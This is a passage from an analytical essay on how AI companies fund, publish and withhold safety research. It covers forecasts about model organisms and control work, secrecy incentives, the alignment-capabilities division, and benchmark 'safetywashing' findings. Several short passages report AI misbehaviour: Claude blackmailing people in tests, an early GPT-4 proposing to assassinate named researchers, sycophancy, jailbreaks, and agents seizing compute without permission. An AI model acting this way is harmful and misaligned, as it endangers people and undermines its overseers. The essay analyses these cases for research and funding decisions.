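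The differences between these numbers are more informative about capture than their small size, which Strauss and colleagues stress. Companies did relatively the most research on accuracy, which customers notice and pay for, and relatively the least on misinformation, which mainly harms people who never bought the product and may have been what the customer wanted.

Medicine and finance fit less well, because hospitals and banks would pay for a reliable model. But many of these papers probably describe new uses of AI, since only about a quarter of the medical ones and a fifth of the financial ones were about safety. The search was also crude. It counted any abstract containing the word "financial" but would miss a study of a deployed chatbot that used none of the chosen words. Most rows had single-digit counts, so a few misclassified papers could change the ratios substantially.

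The universities' 6 per cent suggests that capture isn't the whole explanation, because universities don't need to profit from their research. Their main difficulty is access to data. Companies have records of what users ask, how models answer and where they fail, while outsiders have only press reports of incidents and old or heavily summarised collections of chats. But companies also have a reason not to study their records in public, because the records could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and people suing the company could use them. By 2025 families had sued Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, yet none of the companies' papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots.

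Strauss and colleagues also attribute the gap in research on deployed systems to an outlook common among researchers who worry about human extinction. Researchers with this outlook see the model itself as the source of danger and pay less attention to how people use it. If this outlook shaped company research, developers spent part of their effort on the dangers where they capture the least value from safety research. The gap is therefore mixed evidence for the theory, because it would reflect companies' interests if it came from fear of lawsuits, but not if it came from a sincere belief in catastrophic risk.

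Their figures for influence are less reliable than their counts of papers. They found that companies had far more citations per paper than universities. But their data seem to lack the final InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they included had a total of 17,709 after they divided the credit. An omission that large makes it unwise to rank companies by citations.

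### What became of the 2024 forecast?

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected more work on control, honesty, unlearning and power-seeking, but mostly only if early results were promising or the danger became more visible.

Delaney and colleagues' forecast was wrong about model organisms, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers and fellows released 56 deliberately flawed models in 2026, and OpenAI trained models to be broadly misaligned for its 2025 study of bad advice. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic's researchers, who pioneered the method, might continue even against the incentives of AI companies in general. OpenAI's work is harder to reconcile with the forecast, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to investigate.

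The predicted damage to reputation occurred in a related case. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in tests Claude had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why companies withhold findings, complained that the press had vilified Claude and so punished Anthropic for its openness. Another reader thought Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a desirable feature, and a third pointed out that Anthropic's document described it as concerning. Such research can evidently bring bad publicity, but this did not stop Anthropic from publishing more.

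The forecast for multi-agent safety is harder to check. Even the original count of zero was too low, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledged. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it for reasons such as missing keywords in its title. DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and interacting agents. Companies now have more reason to study the subject, because they sell agents that will increasingly interact with other agents. But it is still difficult to say which company is to blame when two systems fail together.

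Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count with the same categories, so the best later evidence is a list of teams. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists OpenAI teams for robustness, interpretability, oversight and preparing for dangerous capabilities, and mentions plans for one on misalignment. No team's name suggests multi-agent safety or safety by design. This only weakly supports the forecast, because a team may work on more than its name suggests.

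Companies probably still have little interest in safety by design, because it would mean moving away from a way of building AI that already sells. The UK government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme in this field that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. Delaney and colleagues thought the field would need this kind of outside funding.

Control research grew as expected, at least at Anthropic, which had a control team by 2025. A reader of the study by Delaney and colleagues had asked why they did not expect companies to neglect control, since it had no papers and few apparent incentives. They had reasoned that control did not conflict with a company's interests, so companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. The incentive has probably become stronger since then, because a company that can contain an unreliable agent may be able to sell it sooner.

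The forecast was therefore partly right, but it was based on judgements about particular companies and technical prospects as well as incentives. It was most clearly wrong about model organisms, where reasoning from incentives alone gave the most pessimistic answer.

### Why papers are a poor measure of spending

Counts of papers include only the research that companies choose to publish. If that choice depends on who would profit from the paper, the counts misrepresent what research companies do.

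Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company completes 60 projects that improve its product and 40 that don't. It publishes 10 per cent of the first group, because rivals could copy that work, and 50 per cent of the second. Outsiders see 6 papers from the first group and 20 from the second. Product improvements make up 60 per cent of the projects but only 23 per cent of the papers.

In general, if a share *a* of the projects improves the product, and the company publishes a fraction *p* of those and *q* of the rest, their share of the papers is

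*ap*/(*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*).

This equals *a* only when the publication rates *p* and *q* are the same, or when all the projects are of one kind. An outsider would need to know both rates to infer the mix of projects from the papers, and developers don't disclose them.

There is good evidence from other industries that companies publish less when rivals use their findings. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. It treated a citation in a company's own patent as a sign that the company had used its own science, and a citation in another company's patent as a sign that the knowledge had spread to that company. It gave more weight to citations from companies that sold similar products.

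Their model has a company add research until the last unit only just pays for itself:

−*d*<sub>0</sub>(∂*φ*/∂*r*) = *γ* − (∂*Π*/∂*d*<sub>1</sub>)(∂*d*<sub>1</sub>/∂*r*).

Here *r* is the amount of research, *d*<sub>0</sub> is how much the company innovates, and *φ* is its cost per unit of innovation. The left side is therefore what a little more research saves the company when it develops products. On the right side, *γ* is the cost of that extra research, and the last term is the research's effect on the company's profit *Π* through the rival's innovation, *d*<sub>1</sub>. This term is normally negative, because the research helps the rival innovate and the rival's innovation reduces the company's profit. Subtracting it makes the right side larger, so the research must save the company more to be worth doing.

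In the 2020 working version by Arora and colleagues, which covers 3,807 manufacturers, a company went on to publish about 5 per cent less when rivals' citations of its papers doubled, and about 5 per cent more when its own patents' citations of them doubled. Companies were also worth more on the stock market if they used their own science and less if rivals used it.

This comparison may understate the harm, because a promising new field can lead a company and its rivals to do more research at the same time. Arora and colleagues therefore used changes in tax credits that made inventing cheaper for rivals, whether or not the field was promising. With this method, they estimated that publications fell by about 10 per cent, but they did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

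Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from discoveries at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, but the laser printer, which was closer to Xerox's main business, earned enough to repay the investment. Across American industry, it became more common for rivals to use a company's discoveries. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021) reports that companies' patents cited rivals' science about as often as their own in 1990, and twice as often by 2015.

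Arora and colleagues measured research by publications, so they could not fully distinguish a company that did less research from one that did as much but kept more of it secret. Either response would reduce the number of papers that help rivals. They also found that citations by rivals were associated with a lower market value. This is evidence against reputation being the main reason companies publish, because citations that confirmed the quality of a company's research should then be associated with a higher value. AI developers may differ, since they compete hard for researchers and probably rely little on patents.

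### What developers keep to themselves

*On closed-door AI safety research* brings together accounts from current and former staff of the three companies. It expresses confidence that all of them keep some safety research private but much less confidence about why. Some of the possible reasons are commercial, some are dull, and some protect the public:

- Rivals could use the finding to improve their products, or to catch up when safety rules become stricter.
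- The paper would describe a problem that the company hasn't solved, or a solution that it considers too expensive to use.
- Writing a good paper takes time, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one.
- Attackers could use the details, for example of a successful jailbreak.
- Future models might read the paper in training and learn to behave in the way it describes.

Accounts from two people who have worked at OpenAI suggest that outsiders are least likely to see the safety research that is most useful to customers. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work was unpublished. He saw more work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and hidden instructions that hijack a model, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said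 that the company published most of the research it did on extreme risks. If both are right, someone judging OpenAI by its papers would overestimate how much of its safety work concerns extreme risks rather than everyday faults.

Some people at OpenAI had difficulty publishing on extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects, and Gao admitted that he might be unusually good at ignoring it. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish papers that described a problem without offering a solution. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication. Former researchers there said the company was wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom to publish, limited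 mainly by the effort of writing papers, though the company did not publish everything.

Makers of self-driving cars have gone a little further in the same direction. Employees interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. One said that many companies' cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. Buyers already demand safe cars, so a company can profit from being the only one that knows how to prevent crashes.

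One commenter on the essay doubted that this applies to catastrophic risks from AI. As a customer, the commenter would not care how much a supplier added to such a risk, because a catastrophe would affect everyone whichever company they bought from. A developer would therefore gain no sales by keeping secret a method of preventing a catastrophe. The reply was that catastrophic risks often overlap with risks to individual customers. An agent that takes computing power without permission costs its owner money and may also be a sign of something much more dangerous. Companies probably have the strongest commercial reason to withhold methods that deal with both kinds of risk.

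Counts of papers therefore probably exaggerate how much companies work on safety problems that don't affect sales, unless the findings would embarrass them. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability research was relatively unproblematic to publish, for example, so its share of spending may be smaller than its share of papers (19 papers). They thought some robustness research was safer to withhold because it would help attackers, so its share of spending may be larger than its share of papers (10 papers). Human feedback had the most papers even though companies had reason to keep their best commercial methods secret, which makes its lead more impressive. Companies published only one paper on model organisms, perhaps because they did little of this research or because they preferred not to publish it.

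With these adjustments, the theory fits the counts somewhat better. But the adjustments depend on guesses about what companies withhold, and different guesses could make the same counts look like evidence against the theory.

Secrecy about capabilities distorts comparisons between companies too. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified the titles of 59 OpenAI research posts, 86 Anthropic research posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, up to 2025. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate website for alignment research. They also noted that none of the companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, whereas DeepMind freely publishes its scientific projects. DeepMind may look less interested in safety because it has more harmless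 research to publish.

Figures for staff, computing power and budgets would be much better evidence, but the three companies don't appear to publish them by kind of safety research. The lists of teams omit their sizes, and a small team that trains large models can cost more than a big one that writes theory. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement, to certify whether the company shares enough. The same auditors could count unpublished projects and the people working on them without giving rivals the results. The essay also considers a legal duty to publish safety research, but warns that companies might respond by relabelling it as capabilities work or doing less of it. The evidence from Arora and colleagues makes it plausible that companies would do less.

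## Is one line between alignment and capabilities enough to describe the economics?

People who fund or study AI research often divide it into capabilities research and alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Broadly defined, alignment also includes evaluations, threat-model findings and interpretability. Applied to economics, the division implies that companies will pay for capabilities research themselves, so governments and donors should pay for alignment.

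### The case for a single line

Capabilities research usually improves what a company sells. Customers notice when a model writes better code, and they pay for it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) adds that a developer soon learns from users and standard tests whether a model has become more useful. But a change in large-scale risk may show only in rare circumstances that don't arise during development.

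Much alignment research protects people who will never buy the developer's product. Guest and colleagues suggest that a developer may keep much of the value its systems create without bearing a comparable share of the cost of a catastrophe, though they did not try to measure this.

Funders also need a rule they can afford to apply. Suppose every project costs *K*, and a fraction *f* of alignment projects would go unfunded without a grant. A funder who supports every project labeled "alignment" spends *K*/*f* for each one that needed the money. A funder who pays experts *a* per application to check whether the project needs a grant, and funds only those that do, spends *K* + *a*/*f*. Checking is cheaper only when *a* is less than *K*(1 − *f*).

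If a project costs $100,000 and 70 per cent of alignment projects need outside money, having experts check which ones do is worthwhile only if it costs less than $30,000 per application. This assumes that the projects are equally valuable and the experts are always right. Experts make mistakes, which strengthens the case for the simple rule. Relying on a rough label can therefore be sensible for a small funder, even if the label is often wrong.

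### Four objections, and the replies to them

Some alignment work is highly profitable. RLHF is the obvious example, and OpenAI used it twice on GPT-4. According to Guest and colleagues, the first round made the model as helpful as possible to users, and the second made it less harmful. After only the first round, a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Both rounds were alignment work that used the same technique, but the first mostly served customers, while much of the benefit of the second went to other people.

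If all profitable research counts as capabilities, the claim that companies fund capabilities becomes true by definition, and a funder has to work out whether a project is profitable before labeling it. A defender of the two-way division would run into this problem by replying that the first round was capabilities research because it improved the product.

A developer that makes a capabilities discovery may also capture only a small part of its value. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a model design built around attention. OpenAI used it for its GPT models, and most other developers of large language models adopted it. Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out, so a design that Google had given away helped a rival threaten its business. Google uses transformers in its own products and may have gained a lot from them. It probably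 still captured only a small share of their value, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The defender can answer that most of the value Google missed went to other AI companies and their customers. The industry as a whole still has a strong reason to look for better designs, so donors don't need to pay for them. This is a good answer for a donor, but it helps less in predicting what a single company will do, because spillover to rivals can discourage capabilities research much as external benefit discourages research on catastrophic risks.

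Projects within one research area can also differ a great deal. Guest and colleagues include honesty among the areas that mainly reduce risk, but they note that some honesty research would mostly help models answer everyday questions correctly. A developer can charge for more correct answers, but would find it harder to charge for a way to tell whether a model would deceive its overseers about something dangerous. Debate has similarly mixed uses. Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues introduced it as a way for AI systems to learn complex human goals, and also described how it could make image classification more accurate.

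Sorting individual projects instead of whole areas could preserve the division between alignment and capabilities, but only if people agree on how to sort them. Reviewers of *Safeguarding the safeguards* sometimes disagreed with its examples of work that mainly reduces risk. Sorting by project also takes the expert time that the simple rule was supposed to save.

How much value a developer captures also depends on the firm, the law and the date. Guest and colleagues note that several governments have considered rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable in some settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretability tool costs 5 to build and saves any developer 2 by speeding up repairs, so any developer that builds it loses 3. A new rule then lets developers with such a tool sell to banks, which is worth another 10 to a developer that has banks as customers. That developer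 now gains 7 by building the tool, while one that sells only to consumers still loses 3. The date matters too, since the expected financial return on RLHF was small in 2017 and large in 2022.

Defenders of a single line can reply that such changes rarely make the average alignment project a better investment than the average capabilities project, and that a funder can revise its rule when they do. This is reasonable when laws change slowly. But audit and liability laws are meant to change who profits from safety. A government that assumed alignment was always unprofitable might pay for research that its own laws had just given companies a reason to fund.

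### Other places to draw the line

Guest and colleagues distinguish alignment work that reduces large-scale accidents or misuse from alignment work that makes systems more useful. They urge governments, international organisations and charitable foundations to support the first kind. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so a grant for that purpose may only replace money that a company would have spent anyway. Their examples of promising work include making systems honest, stopping them from seeking unnecessary power, noticing when they behave in unfamiliar ways, and building model organisms.

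Guest and colleagues recommend favouring projects with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. This ratio ignores the size of a project, so a funder shouldn't apply it mechanically. A project that reduces risk by 2 units and adds 0.1 units of usefulness has a ratio of 20. One that reduces risk by 50 and adds 25 has a ratio of only 2, but is a much better choice if it costs the same and no company would fund it. The ratio is best treated as a clue to which projects companies will neglect. Guest and colleagues accept that a funder with a lot of money may run out of high-ratio projects and should then consider others.

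Guest and colleagues also warn that alignment work can increase the danger to the public. A developer won't release a system so unreliable that it would probably ruin the company. If alignment research makes the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become worthwhile for the developer while still leaving everyone else worse off in expectation. They call this the "dangerous valley".

For example, suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and 20 to everyone, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost the developer 50 and everyone 1,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of a catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but society gains from the release only if the chance is below 2 per cent. If research lowers the chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the developer goes ahead and expects to gain 5, while everyone together expects to lose 80. The research therefore has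 a positive value to the developer and a negative external benefit. More research could bring the chance below 2 per cent, and a licensing system could block the release until then.

Paul Christiano, who warned against treating every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment, wants researchers to justify each project by arguing that it helps with an important failure. Among the work that would qualify, he lists:

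- preventing failures that are too rare or too serious to learn from in ordinary training;
- getting correct answers where human judges can't easily check them;
- fixing cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't telling people;
- producing small, controlled examples of dangerous behaviour.

Like Guest and colleagues, Christiano looks at what a project would prevent rather than what its technique is called, but he worries less about usefulness. He expects safety research to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed capabilities up. He would therefore support some projects that improve products, if they also address a serious failure. A donor who agreed with him would still have to ask whether a company would pay for those projects.

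### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Funders can't easily apply either rule if they can't tell safer models from merely more capable ones. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the difference. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their main analysis had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
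2. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score. They used the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that best separates the models. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation between them.
3. They compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no consistent relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

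On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model. Ren and colleagues described correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on overseeing AI | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.822 |
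| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.314 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.875 |

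About half the safety tests in the study correlated highly with capability. A company can raise its scores on those tests just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as safety progress. Other tests correlated negatively with capability. The more capable models in the sample flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model safer overall.

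The results could also differ within one area. On calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, Ren and colleagues found that one measure had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy and another only 0.201. The first was the Brier score, which adds a penalty for being wrong to a penalty for misplaced confidence. If a model has confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, a simple version of the score is

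(*p* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*),

where lower is better. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24. One that is 90 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.17. The second model has the better score even though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. The other measure uses only the first part of the formula, so it avoids this problem.

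### Criticisms and later tests

Ren and three colleagues summarised the study online, where readers questioned its method (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*). One commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations partly reflect when the models were released. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability itself did nothing for safety. The correlations could also change depending on which models are included. adamk, who co-wrote the summary, agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical place to start.

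Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that a high correlation matters little if all the models score nearly the same, because no company could advertise a tiny improvement as a breakthrough. adamk largely accepted this too.

Oversight researchers use QuALITY to test whether a method such as debate helps a judge reach the right answer. They can compare the same judge with and without the method. A high correlation between QuALITY scores and capabilities across models doesn't mean that this comparison measures only capability. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model constant, but thought later users of a popular test would often not do so.

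The closest later study partly supports them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was negative. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

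Their result for bias differs from that of Ren and colleagues, who found mostly low correlations. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. In one question from BBQ, a common bias test, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test for which companies report results on new commercial models.

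They also found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, and that tests with the same scoring format tended to agree more than tests of the same concept. Weak agreement may just mean that a concept such as bias has several parts, but it still makes any single correlation between "safety" and capability hard to interpret.

For AI agents, the relation between safety and capability can depend on how researchers score a test and which models they choose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a test of whether models can identify unsafe actions in records of agents' work. When they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.85 for their first nine models but 0.16 after they expanded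 the sample to twenty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several independent groups found more capable agents easier to attack or more likely to misbehave, though it did not verify their results.

### Why the correlation doesn't measure captured value

A correlation with capability describes how test scores vary with capability across models. It doesn't measure whether customers will pay for the improvement, whether rivals can copy the method, or how much of the benefit goes to outsiders, and the share of the value a developer captures depends on all three.

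Two hypothetical techniques are each worth 100 to the world. One makes models more truthful, which correlates strongly with capability. Its developer publishes it, every rival adopts it within weeks, and the developer keeps 5. The other makes models resist jailbreaks, which correlates negatively with capability. Its developer keeps it secret, wins contracts with banks that worry about misuse, and gains 40. Ranking the techniques by their correlation with capability would therefore give the wrong order for how much value their developers capture.

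The correlation is more useful for deciding whether a grant would make a difference. If a property reliably improves as models grow, a donor has less reason to pay for it, because companies will build larger models anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that are likely to remain as models become more capable. Some of those problems will still be profitable to fix. In their sample, flattery got worse as models became more capable, but OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to correct it in GPT-4o.

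### Three ratings instead of one label

A single line between alignment and capabilities is less informative than rating each kind of knowledge on three questions: how much it improves the developer's product, how easily the developer can keep rivals from using it, and how much it benefits people outside the market. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, and apply to a typical large developer in late 2026.

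| Kind of knowledge | Value to the developer's product | Ease of exclusion | External benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | High | Low for the method, medium for the data | Medium |
| Debate | Low now, possibly high later | Low once published | Uncertain, possibly high |
| Safety evaluations | Medium | High for private tests, low for published ones | High |
| Threat-model findings | Low to medium | Low once published | High |
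| Interpretability tools | Medium | High for private systems, low for open software | Medium, possibly high |
| Published model architecture | High | Low | Uncertain, possibly negative |

RLHF and a published architecture have similar ratings for product value and exclusion, although one counts as alignment and the other as capabilities. Developers profit from both mainly through complementary assets. For an architecture, the most important of these may be computing power. Among models without chat training, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between the computing power used in training and the capabilities score. This suggests that a public design is worth most to companies that can afford to train very large models with it, though it doesn't prove that design is unimportant.

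The rating for debate is the least certain. Ren and colleagues list the argument that research on overseeing superhuman systems is really "late-stage capabilities" work, because developers will need better feedback than people can give to keep improving their models. They consider arguments like this unreliable without measurements. If this one is right, companies will eventually have a strong reason to pay for research on debate.

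The ratings can change a donor's decision. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two equally expensive projects: an improvement to RLHF worth 60 to the world, or a safety evaluation worth 40. Both count as alignment, so a foundation that only distinguished alignment from capabilities would choose the RLHF project because it is worth more.

But a company will probably do the RLHF project anyway, because RLHF has high product value. If the foundation puts that chance at 90 per cent, its grant would add an expected 6. If companies have only a 20 per cent chance of building the evaluation, a grant for the evaluation would add an expected 32, so the foundation should fund the evaluation. It should fund the RLHF project instead only if it thinks the chance of a company doing that project is below about 47 per cent.

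If the evaluation's makers could exclude others from using it, the foundation should make the grant conditional on letting any developer use it, while keeping the answers out of training data. The foundation should also look at the particular project before paying, because an evaluation that mainly checked whether one company's chatbot followed its style guide would be worth little to outsiders, and the company would probably pay for it.
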